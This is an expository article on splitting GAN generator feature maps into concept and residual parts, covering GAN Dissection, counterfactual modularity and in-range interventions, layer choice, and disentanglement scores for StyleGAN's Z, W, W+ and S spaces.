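# Splitting the feature maps of a GAN generator into concept parts and residual parts

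## Layered generators and the idea of splitting a feature map

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that makes new images resembling those in a training collection. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection rather than the generator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014.

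A GAN generator turns random numbers into an image through a chain of layers, each of which outputs a block of numbers called a feature map. Splitting a feature map means dividing those numbers into a part that carries one concept and a residual that carries everything else. A concept here is a property that people can name and label in the image, such as "tree" or "smiling". If the split works, someone could remove the trees from a street scene without changing the street, or find where in the network the trees come from.

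### From random numbers to an image

The two halves train against each other. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the original training objective as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $z$ is the random vector (the latent input), $G(z)$ is the generator's image and $D(x)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real. The first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the total, which means telling the two kinds of image apart, and adjusts $G$ to lower it, which means producing images that $D$ scores as real. Nobody tells either network what a tree is. The only label is "real" or "generated", so any notion of a tree inside the generator is a by-product of drawing convincing scenes. The discriminator has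 no further use once training ends, as Karras, Aila and colleagues note in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), and what remains is the generator.

Their model, Progressive GAN, starts training on images of 4 × 4 pixels and gains layers that double the resolution until it reaches full size. Much of the early work on splitting used it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the layer sizes for versions that generate kitchens or churches and have 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of its input, using the same weights at every position. Multiplying these sizes gives the following.

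| Stage | Grid of positions | Channels | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent input $z$ | none | none | 512 |
| Layer 4 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Layer 5 | 16 × 16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| Layer 14 | 256 × 256 | 32 | 2,097,152 |
| Final image | 256 × 256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 196,608 |

The feature map at layer 4, for example, is an 8 × 8 grid of positions with 512 values at each. A slice along one channel is a unit, a grid of 64 values that gives a very coarse picture of where that channel is active. A slice at one position contains 512 values, one from each unit, which together largely determine what appears in the matching 32 × 32 pixel patch of the image. The patch has soft edges because the later convolutions mix neighbouring positions.

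The word "active" can mislead a reader who knows image classifiers, where a unit that responds to lampshades responds to something already in the picture. As Bau and colleagues point out, a generator unit takes its value before any picture exists. The unit is therefore part of the computation that draws a lampshade and cannot be detecting one.

A concept that is clearly represented in one layer may still change in later layers, which don't necessarily just add detail as the grid grows. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) trained a newer kind of GAN, in which the discriminator judges an intermediate image at each resolution, and measured how far each intermediate image was from the final one. The distance was often more than 0.8 times the magnitude of the final image, so the later stages were rewriting much of the earlier output. They measured intermediate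 images in a transformer-based generator, so the result may not carry over to the feature maps of Progressive GAN.

### Why GANs, when other generators lead

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, now lead image synthesis. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) dates their dominance from 2020. Their lead over GANs in quality is modest on some benchmarks. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Hyun and colleagues report an FID of 1.56 for their GAN on a standard set of 256 × 256 images. The best diffusion model in their comparison scores 1.13, but it runs its network 500 times per image, compared with once for the GAN.

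For splitting feature maps, a GAN's single run per image matters more than its speed. A diffusion model produces a new set of feature maps at every step, while a GAN produces one set per image, so a concept could sit in far fewer places. Researchers also still like how GANs organise what they learn. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, on 10,080 images of objects in charcoal, ink and oil styles, without labels for gloss or style. They found that gloss settled mainly in the sixth layer of the model's 16-layer latent space and painting style in the eighth. They then used that latent space to steer a diffusion model, which is hard to control finely through text prompts.

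### The question Bau and colleagues posed

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, cut the generator in two at a chosen layer. Call everything up to and including that layer $h$, and everything after it $f$. Then

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r) = G(z)$$

where $r$ is the feature map and $x$ the image. Since $f$ receives $r$ and nothing else, $r$ must contain the information about every object visible in $x$. There is nothing to discover in that. One could always recover the trees from $r$ by running the rest of the generator and handing the image to a segmentation model, which is a network that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to.

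So Bau and colleagues asked how the generator encodes the information. Doors might emerge as pixel patterns, with no internal variable that stands for a door. Or the generator might contain such variables, which could either cause the doors or merely vary along with them. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, later asked a similar question about how simple a computation is enough to identify the objects from the feature maps.

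The 2018 version of the question takes a precise form. Let $\mathbb{U}$ be the set of all units in the layer, $U$ a chosen subset, $\overline{U}$ the remaining units, and $P$ a set of positions. Is it possible to write

$$r_{\mathbb{U},P} = (r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U},P})$$

so that the appearance of object $c$ at positions $P$ depends mainly on $r_{U,P}$ and is insensitive to $r_{\overline{U},P}$? If 20 units of layer 4 were enough for trees, the concept part would hold 1,280 of the 32,768 numbers and the residual the other 31,488. Finding the right 20 by brute force is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units from 512.

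"Mainly" and "insensitive" are matters of degree, and the degree can differ between objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote in a short follow-up, *On the Units of GANs*, that not every object has a simple causal encoding.

In the equation as written, the residual is only the other units at the same positions. But when Bau and colleagues force units to new values, the residual is everything they did not force, including the same units at all other positions. If someone switches on the door units at one position, the door units next to it stay unchanged, and the later convolutions take both as input.

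StyleGAN and its successors, which many of the later methods use, add a second complication. De Mitri and colleagues describe StyleGAN as first passing $z$ through a small mapping network to get an intermediate vector $w$, which then sets the scale and offset of the channels at every level of the generator. The layers after the cut therefore receive $w$ as well as $r$, so $x = f(r, w)$, and some information about a concept can reach the image without passing through $r$. Splitting $r$ in StyleGAN makes sense only if one holds $w$ fixed in the later layers or counts it as part of the residual.

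### Three forms of split

The form in the 2018 question is a subset of channels. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for the units in $U$ and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ for multiplication channel by channel,

$$r = m \odot r + (1 - m) \odot r$$

The first term is the concept part and the second is the residual. This form needs no new coordinates, and setting a few channels to zero is enough to intervene on the concept. However, it assumes that a small set of channels represents the concept. If smiling is spread thinly over 300 channels that also encode other things, no small $U$ will capture it.

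A direction in channel space drops that assumption. Let $r_p$ be the vector of channel values at position $p$, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the concept. Then

$$r_p = (v^\top r_p)\,v \;+\; \big(r_p - (v^\top r_p)\,v\big)$$

where the first term is the component along $v$ and the second is the remainder at right angles to it. A concept that needs several directions gets a matrix $V$ whose columns have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and the split becomes $r_p = VV^\top r_p + (I - VV^\top)\,r_p$. If the columns of $V$ happen to be single channels, this is the channel subset again.

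Xu and Zheng supply such directions. They enlarge the feature maps of all the layers to the size of the image, stack them, and learn a matrix $T$ whose rows are directions, one for each class, such as hair or hat. A class's score at a pixel is the dot product of its row with the pixel's features, and they assign each pixel to the class with the highest score. A pixel can stop being classed as hair while its component along the hair row stays the same, if its hat score rises above its hair score. The remainder orthogonal to the hair row can therefore still affect whether the pixel is classed as hair. A safer concept part would also include the directions of the competing classes, but it would be larger and less specific.

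The third form is a learned code. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, leave the generator frozen and insert two small networks at the cut, an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$:

$$(c_1, \dots, c_k, u) = e(r), \qquad r' = d(c_1, \dots, c_k, u), \qquad x' = f(r')$$

Each $c_i$ is a named slot, such as "smiling", and $u$ is a free remainder for everything else. In their setting with eight yes-or-no concepts, each concept takes two numbers and $u$ takes 40, so the whole code has 56. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the same change to the "smiling" slot can alter $r$ differently for different faces, which a fixed direction cannot do. However, $r'$ only approximates $r$, whereas the two earlier forms sum to $r$ by construction. The difference $r - r'$ belongs to neither the named slots nor the remainder.

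### A test with two sides

Each of these equations can split any feature map, for any choice of units, direction or code, so being able to split one doesn't show that the part labelled "tree" has much to do with trees. The 2018 question implies a test of this. Changing only the concept part should change the concept in the image, and changing only the residual should not.

Either side alone is easy to satisfy. If the concept part contains every unit in the layer, the first side passes, but no residual is left to test. If the concept part contains only one unit, the first side may still pass even though the generator can draw the object without that unit. Bau and colleagues found a likely example of this second problem in their kitchen generator. The peak value of one unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but the generator also drew large windows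 when that unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them too. The 78.2% figure is also only a correlation, because it was obtained without changing anything in the network.

The second side is harder to run. There are a few obvious ways to change a small concept part, such as setting it to zero or to a value typical of the concept, but there are so many ways to change a residual of 31,488 numbers that an experiment can only sample them.

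An easier check is to test what a simple classifier can predict from each part. He and Gori (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, using brain scans with and without tumours. They split StyleGAN2's input codes, not its feature maps, into a "common" part and a "salient" part that together approximately rebuild the code. The classifier told the two groups apart with 95% accuracy from the salient part and 58% from the common part, where guessing gives 50%. These accuracies show where the information is, but not whether the generator uses it. He and Gori therefore also swapped salient parts between images while keeping the common parts fixed, and a separate image classifier assigned the intended group 93.9% of the time. The swap is the first side of the test. The 58% is only indirect evidence for the second side, because a residual could still affect the tumour through $f$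 even if a simple classifier cannot predict the group from it.

Both sides also assume that one part can change while the other stays fixed. In layer 4 of Progressive GAN, every feature map is computed from just 512 random numbers, so the generator can produce only a small subset of the 32,768-dimensional space of feature maps. Changing one part alone may well give a feature map outside that subset.

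## When the two parts can be changed independently

Changing one part alone can give a feature map that no input would produce. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens and what properties a layer would need to rule it out.

### The generator as a causal graph

A trained generator is already a causal graph, with arrows from the random inputs $z$ to internal variables and from those to the image. An internal variable is usually one channel of a layer. Cutting the generator at that layer gives the graph $z \to r \to x$, with $r = h(z)$ and $x = f(r)$. Each variable has a rule that computes it from the variables before it. An intervention replaces the rule for some units with a chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The resulting image is a counterfactual, the image that the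 same $z$ would have given if those units had taken the chosen value. The network's code specifies the causal graph, whereas in most sciences people have to infer it from data, often with a lot of doubt.

The theory assumes that the inputs fill a box, meaning that each component of $z$ ranges over an interval and any combination of values is allowed. Normally distributed inputs have no bounds, but a box that covers most of their probability is a good approximation. The theory also assumes that different inputs give different images, so one can in principle trace an image back to its $z$ and $r$.

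Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all images the generator can produce and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of all feature maps it can produce at the cut. For a set of units $U$, let $\mathcal{R}_U$ be the set of joint values those units take across all inputs, and $\mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}}$ the corresponding set for the remaining units.

### In-range interventions and Proposition 1

Suppose someone forces the units in $U$ to a value $a$. This turns every image in $\mathcal{X}$ into some other image, through what Besserve and colleagues call the counterfactual mapping:

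$$T_a(x) = f(a,\; r_{\overline{U}}), \qquad r = h(G^{-1}(x))$$

The mapping $T_a$ traces $x$ back to its input, recomputes the feature map, replaces the concept part with $a$, keeps the residual and runs the remaining layers. The intervention is in range if $T_a(x)$ belongs to $\mathcal{X}$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. The paper's term for this is "faithful". The condition is strict because a single image mapped outside $\mathcal{X}$ violates it.

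Their definition of disentanglement starts from a transformation $T$ that turns images in $\mathcal{X}$ into images in $\mathcal{X}$. It is intrinsically disentangled with respect to $U$ if some change $T'$ to the feature map alters only the units in $U$ and satisfies

$$T(f(r)) = f(T'(r)) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in } \mathcal{R}$$

So transforming the finished image gives the same result as changing only those units and then drawing the image.

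By Proposition 1, an intervention on $U$ is in range exactly when its counterfactual mapping is intrinsically disentangled with respect to $U$. Disentanglement implies that the intervention is in range because a disentangled transformation keeps images inside $\mathcal{X}$ by definition. For the converse, suppose the intervention is in range and take any reachable $r$ with image $f(r)$. Because the image determines $r$, the counterfactual mapping recovers $r$, replaces it with $T'(r) = (a, r_{\overline{U}})$ and applies $f$. Hence $T_a(f(r)) = f(T'(r))$, where $T'$ alters only $U$, and the result stays in $\mathcal{X}$ because the intervention is in range.

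The equation in that proof holds for every intervention, so whether an intervention counts as disentangled depends only on whether it is in range. This makes "disentangled" a weaker term than it sounds. If $U$ consisted of half the units for trees and half the units for cars, an intervention on it could still be in range and would then count as disentangled. Finding out whether $U$ has anything to do with trees requires looking at the images.

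### Modularity and Proposition 2

It would be tedious to check every value $a$ against every image. A set of units $U$ is modular if

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_U \times \mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}}$$

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all pairs with one member from each of the two sets. Modularity therefore means that any value the concept part takes can occur with any value the residual part takes.

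According to Proposition 2, if $U$ is modular, any change to $U$ that stays within $\mathcal{R}_U$ is disentangled. Replacing the concept part of a reachable feature map with some $a$ from $\mathcal{R}_U$ leaves the residual unchanged, so the residual is still in $\mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}}$. The new pair therefore belongs to the product of the two sets, which is $\mathcal{R}$, so some input $z'$ produces this feature map. The resulting image is $G(z')$, which is in $\mathcal{X}$, so the change is disentangled by Proposition 1.

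Because $a$ must come from $\mathcal{R}_U$, which contains joint values, it is not enough for each unit's value to be possible on its own. For example, twenty units may each reach their maximum on some image but never all on the same image. Setting all twenty to their maximum could then leave the range even in a modular layer, and so could setting them all to zero. Besserve and colleagues avoid this by copying the values of all the units in $U$ from a second generated image, which produces a hybrid of the two images.

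One simple way to get modularity is to have the two parts depend on separate components of $z$. If $r_U$ depends only on one group of components and $r_{\overline{U}}$ only on the rest, one can choose the first group to produce $a$ and leave the second unchanged. The result is still a valid input because the inputs fill a box, so any allowed values of the two groups can be combined.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that swapping coordinates between reachable points always gives another reachable point if and only if the reachable set is the product of the ranges of its coordinates. The product form is necessary because swaps can build any combination of individually possible values. We start from a reachable point with the right first coordinate, swap in the second coordinate from another reachable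 point, then the third, and so on. If no swap leaves the set, the final combination must be in it. Among convex sets, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition. A disc of radius 1 centered at the origin does not, since mixing the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which lies outside it.

### An example with two inputs

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ each be uniformly distributed over [0, 1]. The feature map has two channels, and later layers copy their values to the brightness of two pixels. The concept part is $r_1$ and the residual is $r_2$.

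If $r = (z_1, z_2)$, the reachable set is the unit square $[0, 1]^2$. Any value of $r_1$ can occur with any value of $r_2$, so the two channels are modular.

If $r = (z_1, z_1 + z_2)$, then $r_1$ still ranges over [0, 1] and $r_2$ ranges over [0, 2]. The product of these ranges is a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high, but the reachable set is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which covers only half the rectangle. It misses a triangle at the lower right and another at the upper left. If an image has $r_2 = 0.2$ and we force $r_1$ to 1, the input would have to satisfy $1 + z_2 = 0.2$. This requires $z_2 = -0.8$, which is outside [0, 1], so no input produces this combination, even though each value is reachable on its own.

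Forcing $r_1$ to any constant takes some images out of range, and how many depends on the constant. Forcing $r_1 = 1$ takes half of all images out of range, and forcing $r_1 = 0.5$ takes a quarter. Copying $r_1$ from a second random image takes a third out of range on average.

The problem here is the choice of coordinates, and someone who knew the formula could fix it. Subtracting the first channel from the second recovers $(z_1, z_2)$ and turns the slanted strip into a square. Equivalently, one could move $r_1$ and $r_2$ together by the same amount.

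### Why not statistical independence

Much of the earlier work on disentanglement tried to make each component of $z$ control one property of the image. Generators sample these components independently, so the properties they control are also statistically independent. Besserve and colleagues reject this requirement because many properties that people care about, such as skin and hair colour, are correlated in the data. A face generator with one independent input for each would produce combinations of skin and hair colour at the wrong frequencies. Internal units can share inputs, so the properties they carry can be correlated, and it may still be possible to change one without changing the other.

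In a third version of the example, $r = (z_1,\; z_2^{\,1+z_1})$. The second channel averages 1/2 when $z_1 = 0$ and 1/3 when $z_1 = 1$, so the channels are statistically dependent. But the second channel still covers all of [0, 1] for any $z_1$, so the reachable set is the full square and the channels are modular.

Modularity is guaranteed if the two parts depend on separate inputs. But those inputs are statistically independent, so the parts are too, and skin and hair colour could not be correlated in such a generator. The approach is motivated by the case where the parts share inputs, and nothing guarantees modularity in that case.

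Independence is also not enough to identify the right properties. Two independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance stay independent after any rotation, so we cannot use independence alone to distinguish "skin" and "hair" from two mixtures of them.

Later work on learned representations has mostly moved in the same direction. In the experiments of *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), methods that assume independent factors failed to separate correlated ones. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replaced independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of factor values can occur. For example, photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so animal and background are dependent even though every combination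 can occur. Their method penalizes missing combinations, and it improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over existing methods. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) reaches the same condition from a causal definition of disentanglement. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, dropped the distribution of the factors altogether and defined them by how they act on the output.

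### How far a real layer falls short

Every unit in a GAN layer is a function of the same $z$. In layer 4 of Progressive GAN, the residual left by a 20-unit concept part contains far more numbers than $z$, so it almost certainly determines $z$, which in turn determines the concept part. Each residual then occurs with only one value of the concept part. Modularity would require each residual to occur with every value of the concept part, which is possible only if the concept part never varies. So a split of this layer by channels is very unlikely to be exactly modular for any interesting concept.

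Besserve and colleagues expect the reachable set to be smaller than the product of the ranges of its variables. They prove exact modularity only for a toy network in which each group of units has its own random number. In the abstract of the version they published in 2020, *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, they call groups of channels in real generators modular "to a certain degree".

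The degree of modularity can be measured in principle. Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which here is the largest distance from any point of the product to the nearest reachable point. It is 0 for the square and about 0.71 for the slanted strip. No sample from a real layer can cover all the combinations, so Roth and colleagues check only pairs of coordinates. A nonzero distance also doesn't always matter, because an unreachable feature map can still give an image in $\mathcal{X}$ if the difference doesn't affect the output of the later layers. Modularity is therefore sufficient for an intervention to be in range, but not necessary.

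### When leaving the range is useful

An out-of-range intervention may saturate later units and cause an artefact, or it may yield a sensible picture that the generator would never otherwise produce. Besserve and colleagues mention both possibilities, and one of their hybrids is a teddy bear in a tree. Staying in range could be a drawback for someone who wants new combinations of object and background.

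In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) aimed to generate images outside the range of the training data. They found the channels that control hair in the last hidden layer of a face generator and changed the weights that turn those channels into colour. The faces kept their haircuts but got fluorescent hair, which is at best very rare in the training photographs. But a good fit to the training images does not guarantee that such changes will make sense. Their toy generator draws a pair of eyes in two steps. The first sets the positions and the second draws an eye at each. Stretching the first step moves the eyes apart. Other pairs of steps produce exactly the same training images, because the second step can undo any difference in the first. Stretching the first step in one of those pairs can have a completely different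 effect.

New combinations are provably correct for one class of generators. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied networks whose image is a sum of separate images, one for each part of the code. They trained one on pictures of two balls at various heights and left out every picture with both balls in the upper half, so the training set formed an L in the plane of the two heights. The network could still draw both balls high, while a network without the additive structure could not. Separating the two balls correctly within the L doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't constrain what the network does elsewhere. However, additive networks cannot represent one object in front of another, which makes them a poor fit for street scenes, where a tree nearly always hides something.

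The variety of the training data matters as well. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), success on unseen combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in the training set than on the number of images. That experiment used diffusion models, but GANs would probably behave similarly.

Leaving the range is harder to justify when the goal is to explain how a generator works. Grant and colleagues describe a small circuit that computes $y = r_1 - r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_4$ and decides by the sign of $y$. On natural inputs $r_1$ always equals $r_2$, so the two cancel and have no effect on the decision. In the state (1, 1, 1, 1), $y = 1$. Copying in $r_2 = 3$ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1), where $y = -1$, changes $y$ to $-1$. The decision flips to match the second state, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that $r_2$ carries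 the decision in normal operation. Grant and colleagues say exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the same error can occur whenever an unnatural state activates units that are otherwise silent.

Measuring how far the altered state is from natural ones may not catch such cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions relied on those pathways. They scored each detector from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Distance to the nearest natural state never scored above 0.62, and on one of their two tasks it scored below 0.5 for every model. A test that restricts later units to their natural ranges scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of those ranges. When only the combination of values was unnatural, as with $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0.2$ above,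 this test's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

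## Choosing the layer and the coordinates

No layer of a real generator is likely to be exactly modular, but layers differ a lot in whether their channels match anything people can name. Someone who wants to separate out the trees therefore has to choose which layer to split. In StyleGAN and BigGAN, another large GAN, they also have to choose which numbers to split, because the later layers receive other inputs besides the feature map.

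### Which layers hold objects

Bau and colleagues compared all 14 internal convolutional layers of a Progressive GAN trained on pictures of living rooms. For each unit, they looked for the object, part or material whose outline best matched the region where the unit was active. Almost no units in the first layer matched anything, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts. In layer 4, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

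GAN generators work from objects to edges, the reverse of image classifiers, which start from pixels. DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, also follows this order. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing filters from its first layer affected high-level facial features, while removing later ones affected edges and textures.

The living-room comparison covers only single units. The first layer carries information about every sofa too, but spreads it over many channels. Its 4 × 4 grid is also too coarse to trace the outline of a lamp, so a unit that represents lamps might still score badly. Layers 4 to 7 are the obvious place to start for a split by channels. A split by directions or by a learned code could work in a wider range of layers.

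Object size can also guide the choice of layer. He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, calculated how much of the image one value in a feature map can influence. For the 128 × 128 feature map of a StyleGAN2 that makes 256 × 256 images, the affected area is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels wide. It starts as one pixel, and the last convolution, which has a 3 × 3 kernel, adds 2. The two convolutions before it add 4 each, because a step on the 128 × 128 grid covers two image pixels. The same calculation gives 59 pixels for the 32 × 32 feature map and 251 for the 8 × 8 one.

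If this matters, a layer should control only features smaller than its field. To test that, He and colleagues trained a network to copy the pose and expression of a reference photograph onto a generated face by adjusting channels in every layer. They then switched off the adjustments in all but a chosen group of layers. The faces were about 142 pixels wide, and the layer numbers start from 0.

| Layers left on | Field width (pixels) | Expression error | Pose error | Identity similarity |
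|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 251–506 | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3–6 | 59–187 | 0.017 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| 6–11 | 7–59 | 0.033 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

As expected, the early layers did best on pose and the middle layers on expression. But the late layers came closer to the target pose than the middle layers did, even though their fields are much narrower than a face and shouldn't allow them to turn a head. According to He and colleagues, the closer match came from tearing the face. So the field width is a rough limit on what a layer can change cleanly, and a low error on the target concept doesn't show that the layer suits it.

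### When the latent input enters again

BigGAN feeds $z$ into its later layers, much as StyleGAN feeds in $w$. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, write the layers of the two designs as

$$\text{BigGAN: } y_i = G_i(y_{i-1}, z) \qquad \text{StyleGAN: } y_i = G_i(y_{i-1}, w), \quad w = M(z)$$

where $y_i$ is the feature map that layer $i$ outputs and $M$ is StyleGAN's mapping network. StyleGAN's first layer starts from a constant, so all the variety between its images comes in through $w$ (and through some random noise that affects fine detail). With $r$ split at the cut, the image is

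$$x = f(r, z) = f(r_U,\; r_{\overline{U}},\; z)$$

The residual is everything except $r_U$, so it includes the other inputs to the later layers. Setting the tree units to zero doesn't change these inputs, which were computed for a scene with trees.

Experiments by Härkönen and colleagues suggest that parts of real concepts do enter after the cut. They found the directions along which StyleGAN2's $w$ varies most, and one of them changed head rotation and apparent gender together. When they applied it only to the inputs of the first three layers, the head still turned but gender changed less, so some of the gender change must have come through later inputs. Another direction mixed lighting with age and hairstyle, but changed lighting more cleanly when applied only from the sixth layer on. Cutting the network before that layer and splitting $r$ would therefore miss at least part of the lighting.

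The cut works for head pose in StyleGAN3, the next version of the design. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) kept the inputs to the first two layers fixed and drew the others at random. All the resulting faces had the same pose, so the feature map after those two layers already determines it. Holding $r$ fixed and drawing new later inputs is also a quick check to run before splitting anything. If the concept changes, no choice of units in $r$ can capture all of it.

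The check combines an $r$ from one input with later inputs from another, which ordinary sampling never does. These combinations should be fairly safe in StyleGAN, because its training includes mixtures of two codes. BigGAN isn't trained on such mixtures, but Härkönen and colleagues found that mixing still worked in it, though its later inputs seemed more entangled than StyleGAN's.

### The spaces Z, W, W+ and S

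Because so much of the image depends on each layer's inputs, one can also split those inputs instead of $r$. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) compared the available coordinates in StyleGAN2. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the space of the original random vectors, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the space of the 512-number vectors $w$ that the mapping network outputs. Normally every layer receives the same $w$. In $\mathcal{W}+$ each layer gets its own $w$, so a 1024-pixel model, which has 18 layers, takes 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

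Before a layer uses its $w$, a learned linear map with an offset turns it into one scaling number per channel. These scaling numbers make up $\mathcal{S}$, or StyleSpace. If $r_i$ is an input channel and $K_{ij}$ the kernel that connects it to output channel $j$, the convolution computes

$$y_j = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,(K_{ij} * r_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} s_i^2\, K_{ijk}^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is the scaling number, $*$ is convolution and $K_{ijk}$ are the individual weights of the kernel. The denominator keeps the size of the output steady. Each $s_i$ multiplies its whole channel by the same factor at every position. Setting $s_i = 0$ is therefore close to switching off unit $i$ across the entire feature map. It isn't quite the same, because the denominator rescales the other channels, and a separate colour layer may still read the unit.

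Each resolution has a colour layer, which converts the feature map into red, green and blue and has its own scaling numbers. The 1024-pixel model has 9,088 numbers in $\mathcal{S}$, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the colour output. When Wu and colleagues changed the 3,040 colour numbers at random, only colours changed, so these channels are of little use for splitting off an object.

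In an ordinary image, all 9,088 numbers in $\mathcal{S}$ are computed from a single $w$ of 512 numbers. Most points in $\mathcal{S}$ therefore can't be reached from any $w$, and changing a single channel usually leads to one of these points. This matters for editing real photographs, which starts with finding a code that reproduces the picture. When Wu and colleagues found these codes by direct optimisation, the copies were most accurate in $\mathcal{S}$ and least accurate in $\mathcal{W}$, but edits to them looked most natural in $\mathcal{W}$ and least natural in $\mathcal{S}$.

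### Scoring the spaces

To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues used three scores that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018. One trains models to predict each attribute from the code and records how important each dimension is to each prediction. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of dimension $i$ for attribute $j$, with $K$ attributes in all. The disentanglement of dimension $i$ is

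$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

The disentanglement score $D_i$ is 1 if dimension $i$ matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all. With two attributes and a split of 90% to 10%, it is 0.53. The overall score averages $D_i$ over dimensions, giving more weight to the important ones. Completeness applies the same calculation to each attribute across the dimensions, and is 1 if each attribute depends on only one dimension. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the attributes.

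Wu and colleagues drew 500,000 random inputs to a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, recorded the codes, and ran 40 attribute classifiers on the images. They kept the 31 attributes for which at least 5% of images were positive and at least 5% negative. For each attribute they used only the images with the top 2% and bottom 2% of classifier scores, half for training and half for testing. Alaluf and colleagues later repeated the comparison on StyleGAN3, using one model trained on faces in a standard position and another trained on unaligned faces.

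| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
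| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

$\mathcal{S}$ ranks first and $\mathcal{Z}$ last every time. Similarly, *LatentSwap3D* (2022) found that the intermediate spaces did better than $\mathcal{Z}$ in three GANs that generate 3D-consistent images.

$\mathcal{W}+$ is missing from the table because its scores come from different images. To get codes that differ between layers, Wu and colleagues joined 18 random vectors from $\mathcal{W}$. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. On these images $\mathcal{W}+$ scored 0.54, 0.64 and 0.94, and $\mathcal{S}$ scored 0.63, 0.81 and 0.98. $\mathcal{W}+$ can safely be compared only with $\mathcal{S}$ in this second experiment, because the change of images and attributes alone lowered the disentanglement score of $\mathcal{S}$ from 0.75 to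 0.63. The matching scores of 0.54 for $\mathcal{W}+$ and $\mathcal{W}$ therefore don't show that the two spaces are equally disentangled. Alaluf and colleagues tried the same thing with StyleGAN3 and judged the scores unreliable, because the classifiers made mistakes on the unnatural faces.

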